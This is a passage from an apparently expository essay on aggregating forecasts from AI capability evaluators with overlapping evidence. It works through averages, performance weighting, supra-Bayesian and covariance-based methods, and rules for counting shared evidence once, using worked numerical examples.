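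The theorems also don't specify how much accuracy an average loses. The loss may be small when everyone has nearly the same evidence. In 1906, visitors to a country fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox they could all see. The average of their 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. By contrast, the Good Judgment Project collected forecasts of world events from people who probably relied on quite different information. Their average probabilities were too close to 50%, and researchers improved them by moving them closer to 0% or 100%, a correction known as extremizing.

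So far we have assumed that forecasters are calibrated, but Satopää shows that averages also fall short when forecasters make random errors. Even with enough forecasters for the errors to cancel completely, the result is the average of the reports they would have made without errors, and that average still wastes information. But he also warns that treating every difference between forecasters as information means counting some of their errors as evidence.

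### Do averages over-count shared evidence?

Researchers disagree about why averages lose information. Satopää writes that Kim and colleagues (2001) and Palley and Soll (2015) attribute the loss to counting shared evidence too many times, but he thinks this is not entirely accurate. In his analysis, an average gives shared evidence the right weight and private evidence too little.

Suppose A and B each estimate how many points above expectations a model will score on a secret test. Between them they have three independent pieces of evidence, whose effects add up. A published report that both have read adds 3 points, A's private evidence adds 6 and B's private evidence adds 3. A therefore estimates 9 and B estimates 6, while someone who had seen all the evidence would estimate 12. The average of the two estimates is 7.5, which includes all 3 points from the published report but only half of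 the 6 from A's private evidence and half of the 3 from B's.

Satopää is right that the shared report counts exactly once. But the other description is also partly true, because a point of shared evidence influences the average twice as much as a point of private evidence. Both descriptions imply this ratio, but they differ on whether the shared weight is too high or the private weights are too low.

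An aggregator can't reduce the weight on the shared report alone, because the evaluators' reports of 9 and 6 don't show which points came from shared evidence and which from private evidence. Reducing the weight on either evaluator's report also reduces the influence of that evaluator's private evidence. Satopää shows that it is better to increase the weights so that they add up to more than 1. If the three effects are equally variable, the best fixed weight for each evaluator's report is 2/3, which gives a combined estimate of 10: 4 points from the shared report, 4 from A's private evidence and 2 from B's. These weights deliberately over-count the shared report to recover more of the private evidence.

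These weights can do worse than averaging in a particular case. If the shared report added 6 points and neither evaluator had found anything else, both would report 6, and the combined estimate would be 8 instead of 6. But the weights reduce the expected squared distance from the full-evidence answer by a third compared with averaging. To choose them, the aggregator has to know how much each evaluator's reports vary and how strongly the two evaluators' reports are correlated.

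The logarithmic pool follows the same pattern, because independent pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale. In the overlapping version of the running example, the full-evidence odds were 1/4 × 3 × 2 × 4, and the equal-weight pool is 1/4 × 3 × √2 × √4, or about 2.12. The pool counts the prior and the shared report once, but it replaces each private likelihood ratio with its square root. With ten evaluators, it would replace each private likelihood ratio with its tenth root, so a discovery made by only one of them would have almost no effect on the pooled odds.

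Over-counting describes the problem better when the pieces of evidence are repeated measurements of one quantity. Suppose A and B each see a shared measurement and a private one, all three measurements are equally precise, and there is almost no prior knowledge. The full-evidence answer is then the average of the three, with a weight of 1/3 on each. If A and B each report the average of the two measurements they saw, the average of their reports gives the shared measurement a weight of 1/2 and each private one a weight of 1/4. No other fixed weights on the two reports would do better, so the aggregator needs more information, such as each evaluator's prediction of what the other will say.

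### Weights based on past performance

Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the melting of ice sheets, and to advise on a long volcanic eruption in Montserrat. The experts estimate unknown quantities, answering each question with a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. About ten of the questions are the test questions, called calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

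Each expert gets a calibration score. If her ranges are accurate, in the long run 5% of the true answers will fall below them, 45% between the bottom and her median, 45% between her median and the top, and 5% above. Her score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would, by chance, depart from these proportions at least as far as she did.

For example, suppose all ten true answers fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, five on each side of her medians. Her score is about 0.55. For another expert, two true answers fall below his ranges, three fall above them, and five fall inside, including three below his medians. His score is about 0.014, because if his 90% ranges were accurate, half the true answers would rarely fall outside them.

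The information score is higher for experts with narrower ranges, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width. An expert's weight is then proportional to:

calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores affect the weights most in this formula, because they can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores typically vary by less than a factor of 3. The second expert would need an information score about 40 times the first expert's to get the same weight.

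The weights go into a linear pool, which averages the experts' full probability distributions rather than the ends of their ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A linear pool assigns probability to both experts' ranges.

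Averages of single best guesses may also be unstable. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that errors in experts' guesses seem to include many extreme outliers, and uses simulations to show that averages of such numbers may never converge as the group grows. This could affect estimates of open-ended quantities, such as how many times faster AI makes a company's research. It matters less for probabilities, which can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

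### Do performance weights work?

Experts differ in calibration. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the Classical Model and found that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate.

Cooke and colleagues tested performance weights on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. In each study, they set the weights using about 80% of the questions and measured performance on the rest, then repeated this for different splits. A study with ten questions has 45 possible splits into eight and two. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be less than one in five million.

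The combined score is calibration multiplied by information, and performance weights improved it by raising information. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights therefore produced distributions that were narrower but somewhat less statistically accurate. Whether that is preferable depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer a wider range that is more likely to include the worst case.

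The benefit was also larger when all the weight went to one expert. The typical ratio of combined scores was 2.0 in those cases and 1.4 otherwise. Much of the advantage may therefore come from finding one very good expert and ignoring the rest.

Experts who do well on the calibration questions may just be lucky, a criticism that Cooke and colleagues attribute to Wilson (2017) and Wilson and Farrow (2018). To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each panel, which would make little difference if the experts were equally good. The real panels differed from the scrambled ones far more than chance could plausibly explain. But luck remains a possible explanation in some panels. Cooke estimates that about a fifth to a quarter of a later set of 58 studies may have no lasting differences between the experts.

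The cross-validation has other weaknesses. Two test questions reveal little about any one study, and Cooke acknowledges that the test can't include the version of the method that chooses the cut-off to maximise the combined score. Earlier tests with different methods gave uneven results. More tests by people who didn't develop the method would also be useful.

### When access varies from question to question

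Performance weights have a further limitation for AI evaluations. Suppose evaluator A has tested a model's hacking ability thoroughly but barely looked at its knowledge of biology, and B has done the opposite. A single weight for each evaluator will be wrong for at least one subject. The weights could also mislead if evaluators' access changes after the calibration questions. A developer's team might earn a high weight on models whose internal results it had read, then keep that weight when judging a rival's model without such access.

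Cooke describes a version of the method that partly addresses this by calculating a separate information score for each question. A could give a wide range for the biology question, which would lower A's weight on that question only. This requires evaluators to recognise how little they have seen. Cooke says anecdotal evidence suggests that they get better at this with training in probabilistic assessment.

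Even these flexible weights don't measure who shares evidence with whom. If a third evaluator, C, has read only the documents that B has read, giving B and C separate weights can make those documents count twice. And if A and B are both calibrated but have different evidence, their weights still produce an average. Suppose B's greater access gives B twice A's information score, and therefore two-thirds of the weight. If A reports 60% and B reports 75%, the result is again 70%, which is too low in all three versions of the running example.

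### A panel of judges with the same evidence

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, compares an average with a single well-chosen judge. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them. The researchers wanted to know whether transcripts of correct solutions still contain evidence about which models are more capable.

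In one study, researchers showed an AI judge two models' correct solutions to the same problem and asked which came from the more capable model. They already had capability estimates for seven or eight older models in each subject. By having the judge compare new models with these, they turned its choices into predictions of the new models' capabilities. They then checked the predictions against the new models' results on harder problems, which the judge never saw.

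The main test covered 16 new models in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The judge's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26 on the study's capability scale, compared with 1.37 from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average older one.

For each subject and six-month period, the researchers chose the judge from the three strongest older models. They left out each older model in turn, predicted its capability from the others, and picked the judge whose predictions were best. This resembles an extreme form of performance weighting that gives all the weight to the judge that did best on questions with known answers.

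Averaging the predictions of all three candidate judges generally gave an error similar to that of the chosen judge. In maths, however, it substantially reduced the error in two periods, from 1.61 to 0.58 for models from early 2024 and from 3.97 to 2.75 for models from early 2025. In both periods, the chosen judge had done no better than assuming that all the new models were average. So averaging several judges may offer some protection against choosing a bad one.

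The comparison used only problems that all three judges had assessed, so the judges saw the same transcripts. The panel had no private evidence to combine and could only average out differences in how the judges interpreted those transcripts. The judges probably shared some errors too. Giving a judge more problems often brought little improvement, which the researchers attribute to systematic bias in the judges. For example, judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the maths ability of the first reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought.

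The study is therefore weak evidence about panels whose members have different access, but it shows that access can matter for a single judge. In cybersecurity, hiding the models' reasoning raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding their tool use raised it to 0.79. In coding, hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, but hiding tool use made almost no difference. A cybersecurity panel in which one judge saw only the reasoning and another saw only the tool use would be much closer to the situation of A and B.

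## Supra-Bayesian methods, which treat each judgement as data

An average treats an evaluator's number as a candidate for the answer. A supra-Bayesian aggregator treats it as an observation, much as a doctor treats a thermometer reading, and asks how probable that observation would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The aggregator starts from a prior and updates it on all the reports together:

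new odds = prior odds × (probability of these reports if the claim is true ÷ probability of these reports if it is false)

The number in a report affects the answer only through this ratio. An evaluator might report 90% for every model that has a certain capability and 80% for every model that lacks it. She is badly calibrated, and an average would count her 80% as support for the claim that the model has the capability. A supra-Bayesian who knew how she reports would conclude from the 80% that the model lacks it.

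Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, credits Morris with formally setting out the approach in 1974. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris considered a decision maker who consults one calibrated expert about a continuous quantity. He proved that she should multiply the expert's probabilities by her own prior and rescale the result to sum to 1.

If the expert and the aggregator share some information, this product counts it twice. For example, suppose the aggregator's prior for a yes-or-no claim is 20% and the expert reports 60%. If she started from 50%, her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the aggregator should move to 27%. If she started from 20%, the ratio is 6, and the aggregator should move to 60%.

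Lindley, Winkler, French and others built models on the normal distribution. French notes in *Introduction to Expert Judgement* that correlations between experts are easy to handle in such models. Genest and Zidek surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), and Dietrich quotes their complaint that weights distinguish between experts only "in vague, somewhat ill defined ways". A supra-Bayesian doesn't choose weights directly. If the result is a weighted average, the weights follow from what the aggregator assumed about the evaluators' errors. A survey by Koliander (2022) still lists the supra-Bayesian approach as one of three ways to combine probability distributions for continuous quantities, and notes that no method is universally accepted.

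### What the aggregator has to specify

Yes-or-no verdicts make the requirements easiest to see. Suppose the aggregator gives a claim about a model a prior of 20%, so the odds are 1/4, and both evaluators say yes. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The aggregator first needs to estimate each evaluator's reliability, perhaps from their past judgements of models whose abilities are now known. If evaluator A said yes for 80% of the models that had the capability and 20% of those that lacked it, a yes from A has a likelihood ratio of 4. If evaluator B's rates were 90% and 30%, a yes from B has a ratio of 3.

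If the two verdicts are conditionally independent, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 3 = 3, a probability of 75%. But suppose A and B use the same faulty grading software and so tend to make the same mistakes. The aggregator then needs to know how often B says yes when A has said yes. If that rate is 95% for models with the capability and 60% for models without it, B's yes multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. The odds become 1/4 × 4 × 1.6 = 1.6, a probability of 61%.

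B's overall reliability is the same in both calculations. Only the dependence between the evaluators differs, and the aggregator can't find it by studying each evaluator's record separately. A complete description of two yes-or-no evaluators also requires six probabilities besides the prior, and this rises to 62 for five evaluators and 2,046 for ten. Every practical supra-Bayesian method therefore assumes some simpler structure.

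Percentages can be easier to use than verdicts because the aggregator may not need to estimate each evaluator's reliability separately. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) starts from an aggregator who would adopt either expert's probability on hearing it alone. The likelihood ratio of each report is then the reported odds divided by the prior odds, as in the running example. The aggregator must still estimate the dependence between the reports.

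The aggregator's own knowledge may also overlap with the evaluators'. A regulator who read the published test report before consulting A and B already has some of their evidence in the prior. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, distinguish a decision maker with real prior beliefs from a study meant to report what a "rational scientist" would conclude from the experts. For such a study, they recommend a prior with as little information as possible, so that the knowledge comes from the experts.

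### Winkler's model for numerical estimates

Some questions about AI models have numerical answers, such as the average score a model would get over a very large set of tasks. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model for combining numerical judgements when the sources depend on one another. In the simplest form of Winkler's model, each estimate equals the true value plus an error, and the errors are jointly normal with mean zero.

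The aggregator describes the errors with a covariance matrix, Σ, which has a row and a column for each evaluator. The diagonal holds the variance of each evaluator's error, which is its average squared size. The other cells hold the covariances, which are positive when two evaluators tend to err in the same direction.

Let x be the list of estimates, θ the true value and u a list of ones of the same length. The probability density of seeing these estimates, given θ, is proportional to:

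exp[−½ (x − θu)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − θu)]

If the aggregator has almost no prior knowledge of θ, the updated distribution for θ is proportional to the same expression. Multiplying out the exponent and keeping only the terms that contain θ leaves:

−½ [θ² (uᵀΣ⁻¹u) − 2θ (uᵀΣ⁻¹x)]

Completing the square turns this into the formula for a normal distribution, with:

mean = uᵀΣ⁻¹x ÷ uᵀΣ⁻¹u

variance = 1 ÷ uᵀΣ⁻¹u

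The mean is a weighted sum of the estimates, with weights that add up to 1 and are proportional to Σ⁻¹u, the inverse covariance matrix multiplied by a vector of ones. An aggregator with prior knowledge can treat it as one more estimate with its own variance.

With two evaluators, no matrix algebra is necessary. If their errors have variances a and b and covariance c, then:

A's weight : B's weight = (b − c) : (a − c)

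variance = (ab − c²) ÷ (a + b − 2c)

When A and B are equally accurate, they get equal weights whatever the covariance, so a plain average is the best estimate available. The covariance still determines how confident we should be in that average.

### Six observations, four observations and two in common

Suppose A and B each estimate the average score from a set of test sessions. Each session gives the true average plus an independent error with a variance of 1. A reports the average of 6 sessions and B the average of 4, but 2 sessions appear in both sets. The aggregator knows these numbers but hasn't seen the results of individual sessions.

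A's estimate has a variance of 1/6 and B's has a variance of 1/4. Each shared session has a weight of 1/6 in A's average and 1/4 in B's, so the two shared sessions give the estimates a covariance of 2 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/12. The weights on A's and B's estimates are therefore in the ratio (1/4 − 1/12) to (1/6 − 1/12), which gives 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.139.

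Someone with all the session results could average the 8 distinct sessions and get a variance of 0.125. The aggregator can't match this because the reports don't separate the shared sessions from the others. The ideal weight is 0.125 for every session, but the combined estimate gives each shared session a weight of 0.194, each of A's private sessions 0.111, and each of B's 0.083.

A plain average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.146, only 5% more than the best combination. An aggregator who wrongly assumed independence would use weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The actual variance would be 0.140, which is also close to the best, but the aggregator would believe it was 0.100, as if there were 10 separate sessions. In this example, ignoring the overlap barely harms the estimate but makes the claimed margin of error much too small. Hartley and French report a similar problem in early Bayesian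 models, which treated experts as interchangeable and did not consider calibration. The resulting distributions were often far too narrow.

Zeckhauser solved the general version of this example in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1971), a decade before Winkler's paper. He showed that each investigator's weight should be proportional to the number of observations that only that investigator has, here 4 and 2. He also calculated the size of a single sample that would be equally informative, which here is 7.2 sessions. The aggregator therefore loses the equivalent of 0.8 of a session by not knowing which results were shared.

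| Sessions in both sets | A's weight | B's weight | Variance | Equivalent number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.120 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.139 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 6 |

In the last row, all of B's sessions are among A's, so their evidence is nested and B's weight is zero. No special rule is needed for this case, because the zero weight follows from the covariance, which has risen to 1/6 and equals A's variance.

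Dependence also limits how much additional evaluators contribute. If n equally accurate evaluators have errors with pairwise correlation r, their average is as informative as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above 2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) likewise treated a group of dependent experts as equivalent to a smaller or equal number of independent ones. A fifth team that runs the same public benchmark with the same software may therefore add very little.

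### When a weight turns negative

The formula gives B a negative weight if the covariance is larger than A's variance. To check for this, the aggregator can consider how much too high they would expect B's estimate to be if they learned that A's was 1 point too high. If they would expect exactly 1 point, B's weight is zero, and if they would expect more, it is negative. In the example with two shared sessions, they should expect half a point, so B's weight is positive.

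This can happen when one evaluator gives shared evidence too much weight, but not when both report plain averages of equally good observations. Suppose A and B have both read a published result, and A has also made an equally good private measurement. A should weight the two equally, but gives the published result a weight of 3/4 and the private measurement 1/4. B repeats the published result.

If each measurement has an error variance of 1, A's report has a variance of 0.625, B's has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.75. The best weights are then 2 for A and −1 for B. If A reports 58 and B reports 60, the combined estimate is 2 × 58 − 60 = 56, which is lower than either report. The published result was 60, so A's private measurement must have been 52, since 3/4 × 60 + 1/4 × 52 = 58. A should have reported the average of the two measurements, which is also 56. Subtracting B's report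 removes the excess weight that A gave to the published result.

Such weights are risky if the covariance is only a guess. If the true covariance in this example were 0.5, the best weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the weights of 2 and −1 would produce an estimate with a variance of 1.5, far worse than relying on A alone. Winkler warned that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. An aggregator with little data on past errors might reasonably set negative weights to zero, accepting some loss of accuracy if the guessed covariance is right in order to avoid a large error if it is wrong.

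### Deferring to two experts

Winkler's model handles estimates of a quantity, while Weatherson uses three games with marbles to work through the same problem for the probability of a yes-or-no claim. If an aggregator called Player heard from only one of two experts, Ivy or Zack, he would adopt that expert's probability. The games differ in how the experts' evidence is related, which changes what Player should believe after hearing from both.

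In every game, an urn contains 25 white and 25 black marbles. Carmen, who runs the game, secretly marks one at random. The claim is that the marked marble is white.

#### Separate jars

Carmen puts the marked marble in a jar with nine others from the urn and shows the jar to Ivy. Ivy can't tell which marble is marked, so if she counts seven white marbles out of ten, she reports 70%. Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a fresh random nine and shows the jar to Zack.

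Player can work out from each report exactly what that expert saw. If the reports are y and z, the right answer is:

yz ÷ [yz + (1 − y)(1 − z)]

This is the familiar rule for conditionally independent evidence, with a prior of 50%, so two reports of 70% again give 84%. Weatherson credits Easwaran and colleagues (2016) with an earlier and more general version. The rule conflicts with the common requirement that an aggregator agree with experts who agree with each other. Weatherson thinks this requirement must be dropped, because Player knows how many white marbles were in each jar and only needs to apply Bayes' rule to those numbers.

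#### Some marbles in common

Experts usually share some training, and an outsider often can't identify what they learned from it. The second game represents this by having Carmen replace only some of the nine unmarked marbles before she shows the jar to Zack. Player knows how many she replaced, but not their colours.

The exact answer has no neat formula, so Weatherson calculated it by computer for each combination of reports. As Carmen replaces more marbles, the answer moves away from 50% in nearly equal steps. This suggests an approximation:

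(1 − k) × equal-weight logarithmic pool + k × answer for independent evidence

Here k is the proportion of the evidence that is independent. If both experts report 70% and half of their evidence is independent, the approximation gives about 77%, halfway between 70% and 84%. The approximation was very close to the exact answers for most of the combinations Weatherson plotted, but slightly off when both experts were nearly certain.

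Weatherson sees no need to use a plain average, even as a shortcut, because the logarithmic pool and the independent answer are both easy to calculate. But the approximation assumes a prior of 50% and equally well-informed experts, so an aggregator would have to adapt it before applying it to A and B, whose prior was 20% and who may have had unequal access.

#### One expert knows more, but which?

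In the third game, Carmen shows one expert a jar of 20 marbles, including the marked one. She then removes 10 unmarked marbles at random and shows the remaining 10 to the other expert. The second expert is better informed, because she knows the marked marble is one of 10 rather than one of 20. Player doesn't know which expert saw which jar. The expert who saw 20 marbles rounds her report to the nearest 10%, because a report such as 65% would reveal which jar she saw.

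| The two reports | Player's best answer |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 90% |
| 40% and 80% | 80% |
| 50% and 70% | 67.5% |
| 50% and 60% | 56.1% |
| 30% and 70% | 50% |

Player should usually side with the expert whose report is further from the prior. Levinstein (2015) calls a strong form of this rule Thrasymachus' Principle. The rule works because the share of white marbles tends to be further from one half in a jar of 10 than in a jar of 20, so a report far from one half suggests that the expert saw the smaller jar. But when the reports are 50% and 60%, Player's answer should fall between them, partly because the 60% may have been rounded up from 55%.

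If the aggregator knew that either A or B had seen everything, but not which, the principle would favour B's 75%, because it is further from the prior of 20% than A's 60%. But the argument assumes that both evaluators are calibrated. Overconfident evaluators also have strong opinions, so an aggregator who always followed the strongest opinion would often follow an overconfident evaluator.

Weatherson leaves open what to do when experts already know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In games like these, rational experts who knew each other's probabilities would have to agree, so a lasting disagreement means at least one of the model's assumptions is false.

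### Grouping experts by background

Specifying a covariance for every pair of evaluators soon becomes impractical, since even ten evaluators form 45 pairs. Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, use a simpler, hierarchical model that groups experts with similar backgrounds or schools of thought. Each expert's view varies around her group's view, and each group's view varies around an overall consensus, which the aggregator wants to estimate.

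For example, suppose three of a developer's teams each estimate that a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, and one outside team estimates 16 hours. Estimates vary between groups with a variance of 4 and within groups with a variance of 1. Averaging the developer's three estimates reduces the within-group variance to 1/3 but leaves the variance of 4 that they share as a group, so the average has a variance of 4.33. The outside team's estimate has a variance of 5. With almost no prior knowledge, the best combined estimate gives the outside team 46% of the weight and is 12.8 hours.

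A plain average of the four estimates would give the outside team 25% of the weight and come to 11.5 hours. In the hierarchical model, the outside team would keep more than 44% of the weight even if a hundred of the developer's teams all estimated 10 hours. This keeps the aggregator from counting those teams' shared background repeatedly.

Albert and colleagues used their method in two studies. In the first, on how the dose of *Listeria* bacteria affects infection in mice, the model included variation between experts and within each expert's answers. In the second, on how long PhD students at one school took to submit their theses, the model had three levels of variation.

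Their article drew published comments. According to Hartley and French, the commenters discussed two gaps in the model, which did not explicitly show how to correct experts with known calibration problems or how to decide which experts belonged together. Hartley and French try to fill both gaps by asking the experts test questions with known answers.

A calibration method adapted from Clemen and Lichtendahl estimates how much too narrow each expert's ranges tend to be, while allowing for overconfidence shared by several experts. If an expert gives a best guess of 10 and a range of 8 to 13, and her past ranges have been half as wide as they should be on each side of her best guess, the aggregator stretches this range to 6 to 16. Performance weights would instead give her little or no influence. If her bias is consistent, correcting it preserves more of what she knows than down-weighting her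 does.

Hartley and French form the groups by comparing the experts' best guesses on the test questions. An algorithm puts experts with similar answers together, and people then check whether the groups make sense. This check matters because experts could give similar answers without sharing a background. Two who have never read the same document may both answer accurately, and the algorithm could then group them because of their skill.

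The groups are also a crude description of what AI evaluators have seen, because Hartley and French allow each expert to belong to only one. An outside tester might have seen the same private developer report as one reviewer and the same government institute's test results as another. Placing the tester in either reviewer's group would miss the evidence shared with the other.

### Are these methods more accurate than averages?

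Bayes' rule does best on average if the aggregator has the right likelihoods, but they may be wrong, and a simpler rule may then have smaller errors. Clemen (1989) reviewed the literature on combining forecasts and concluded that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with more complex ones. The example with 6 and 4 sessions suggests one reason. When evaluators are about equally accurate, a plain average is close to the best estimate, so even a small mistake in the assumed dependence can cancel the benefit of a more complex rule.

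This evidence is less reassuring about probabilities. In the running example, an average gives 67.5% where the right answer may be 95%, so a better rule could improve the estimate far more. Wrongly treating A and B as independent could also do more harm.

Hartley and French tested their model against equal weighting and Cooke's Classical Model, using existing data from two studies, one on health insurance and one on the transmission of chronic wasting disease, which affects deer. Two studies are too few to establish a general advantage, especially compared with the 49 that Cooke and colleagues used to test performance weights. Hartley and French accept that a Bayesian model is more complex than a weighted average and must outperform the Classical Model on some criterion to be a practical choice. They also report wide agreement that each approach may do better in some contexts.

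### Can anyone specify the likelihoods for a one-off question?

Dietrich calls the supra-Bayesian approach "very general and elegant", but says that having to specify priors and the likelihoods of the experts' reports is a problem. He instead derives a combining rule from axioms about rational individuals and groups. French also says the likelihood is "difficult to define", partly because of correlations between experts and differences in how they use the scale.

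For a question that comes up every day, such as whether it will rain, records can show how often two forecasters make the same mistake. But a question about a new AI model may never come up again in the same form. The evaluators will have different access to the next model, and some of their past judgements may never be confirmed or refuted. The aggregator then has to estimate the probability of a pair of reports from few similar pairs, and a precise answer based on invented likelihoods can look more reliable than it is.

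Averaging also commits the aggregator to a view about the evaluators, so it doesn't avoid the problem. In Winkler's model, equal weights for two evaluators are best only if they are equally accurate. For probabilities from calibrated evaluators, the assumptions needed to justify averaging are even stranger. The objection is therefore a reason to be cautious about any single answer, including an average, and the replies to it make that caution more precise.

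One response is to repeat the calculation under several assumptions about how much the evidence overlaps. The nested, overlapping and disjoint versions of the running example gave 75%, 86% and 95%. A company that strengthens its security whenever the probability exceeds 50% should do so in all three cases, so it doesn't need to know which is right. If its threshold is 90%, the decision depends on the overlap, and it is worth some effort to find out what A and B saw.

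However, a sensitivity analysis covers only the possibilities that someone thinks to include. The range from 75% to 95% doesn't cover the possibility that pieces of evidence interact, as warmth and wind did in the storm example.

Another reply is to put a prior on the dependence itself. In the case of the two forecasters who each report a probability of 2/3 that a coin is two-headed, the aggregator might think it equally likely that they watched the same flip or different flips. Both forecasters would see heads 3/4 of the time if they watched the same flip and 5/8 of the time if they didn't. Their matching reports therefore raise the probability that they watched the same flip from 50% to 55%. Weighting the two possible answers, 2/3 for the same flip and 4/5 for different flips, by these updated probabilities gives a 73% probability that the coin is two-headed.

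Weatherson points out that an aggregator who is unsure how much evidence two experts share can't average the answers using the original probabilities, because the reports are also evidence about the sharing. In the second marble game, reports of 40% and 70% are possible only if Carmen replaced at least three marbles. But one pair of reports is usually weak evidence about the sharing, so although a prior on the dependence makes the uncertainty explicit, the answer still depends on that prior. If the aggregator had started with an 80% probability that the forecasters watched the same flip, the answer would be 69%, and with a 20% probability it would be 77%.

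The most useful reply, where possible, is to ask how the evaluators reached their judgements. Clemen and Winkler (1993), in *Aggregating point estimates*, use people's assessments to model the sources and the dependence between them, and illustrate the method with the health risks of ozone. An aggregator could do the same for AI evaluators by asking which versions of the model each one tested, which documents they read and whose software graded the results. The aggregator could also ask someone who knows both teams' methods, "If A's estimate turned out to be 10 points too high, how far off would you expect B's to be?" An answer of 5 points is half of A's error, as in the example with two shared sessions. Multiplying that half by an estimate of A's variance gives the covariance that Winkler's model needs.

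These questions help with a one-off decision because they don't require a long record of similar cases. The answers will still be rough, because evaluators may forget where an idea came from or be unable to disclose what a developer showed them in confidence. If A and B both list the same test report, the aggregator still has to find out how much it changed each one's judgement.

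## Counting shared evidence once

If evaluators A and B have read the same test report, an aggregator can avoid counting it twice without a full model of their errors. The aggregator needs only one extra number, the probability that someone would assign to the claim after seeing only the evidence A and B share. The rule that uses this number extends the rule for disjoint evidence.

### Evaluators with nothing in common

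For any number of evaluators whose evidence is disjoint and conditionally independent, the rule is:

combined odds = product of all the reported odds ÷ (prior odds)^(number of evaluators − 1)

Bordley used axioms to derive a multiplicative formula for combining experts' probabilities in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (1982), and Dietrich later derived the version above. The division is necessary because every report already includes the prior. As Dietrich explains, multiplying the reports counts the prior once for each evaluator, so dividing by it one time fewer than the number of evaluators leaves it counted once.

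Skipping the division can cause a large error. Suppose the prior is 20% and three evaluators with separate evidence each report 40%. The combined answer should be 83%, but multiplying the three odds without dividing gives 23%, because the low prior counts three times. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) treats the plain product as an approximation for when whoever combines the reports has only the final probabilities.

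To avoid this problem, Dietrich asks each person for two probabilities, one based on what everyone in the group knows and one based on everything that person knows. Converting both to odds and dividing the second by the first gives the strength of the person's private evidence, so nobody has to disclose the evidence itself. This could suit AI evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. B could report probabilities of 20% and 75% without disclosing the developer's internal results, although others could still work out how strong those results were.

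Dietrich calls the first probability a prior, but it need not come first in time. It reflects any evidence the whole group has seen, such as a published test report.

### What the rule assumes

Dietrich derives the rule from four assumptions:

- Each person updates on their own evidence by Bayes' rule.
- The group's probability is the one that a single Bayesian would hold after seeing everybody's evidence.
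- The group accepts each person's own view of how probable their evidence would be if the claim were true, and if it were false.
- The different people's private evidence is conditionally independent.

The third assumption is the hardest to accept for AI evaluations. Dietrich defends it by arguing that people often can't assess evidence they haven't seen, and that the person who saw it may be unable to describe it fully. For example, one juror might notice a suspicious smile that the others wouldn't have recognised as suspicious. But under this assumption, a group that included METR and Anthropic would have to accept Anthropic's reading of the staff survey that METR criticised, so the rule can't correct a member who has misread the evidence.

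Like Weatherson, Dietrich rejects the requirement that a group adopt any probability its members all agree on. He argues that it makes sense only for priors. The priors all rest on the same information, so if everyone has the same prior, combining them adds no evidence that could change it. Final probabilities can also reflect private evidence, so the group should keep a unanimous figure only in special cases, such as when nobody's private evidence favours either side.

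Dietrich does accept averaging when the group wants to represent its members fairly, or when they disagree only about how to interpret the same information. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) similarly argues that a linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way of reaching the most accurate belief.

### Two evaluators who read the same report

For two evaluators with overlapping evidence, the rule becomes:

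combined odds = A's odds × B's odds ÷ odds warranted by the shared evidence alone

To see why, we can write each evaluator's odds as a product:

A's odds = prior odds × shared likelihood ratio × A's private likelihood ratio

B's odds = prior odds × shared likelihood ratio × B's private likelihood ratio

Multiplying the two evaluators' odds together counts both the prior and the shared evidence twice. Each should count only once, so we divide the result by the prior odds times the shared likelihood ratio. This divisor is the odds someone would give after seeing only the shared evidence.

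In the running example, the published test report raises the odds from 1/4 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. The combined odds are 1.5 × 3 ÷ 0.75 = 6, a probability of 86%. An aggregator who ignored the overlap would divide by the prior odds of 1/4 instead and get 18, a probability of 95%. That would put the chance that the model lacks the capability at 5% when it should be 14%.

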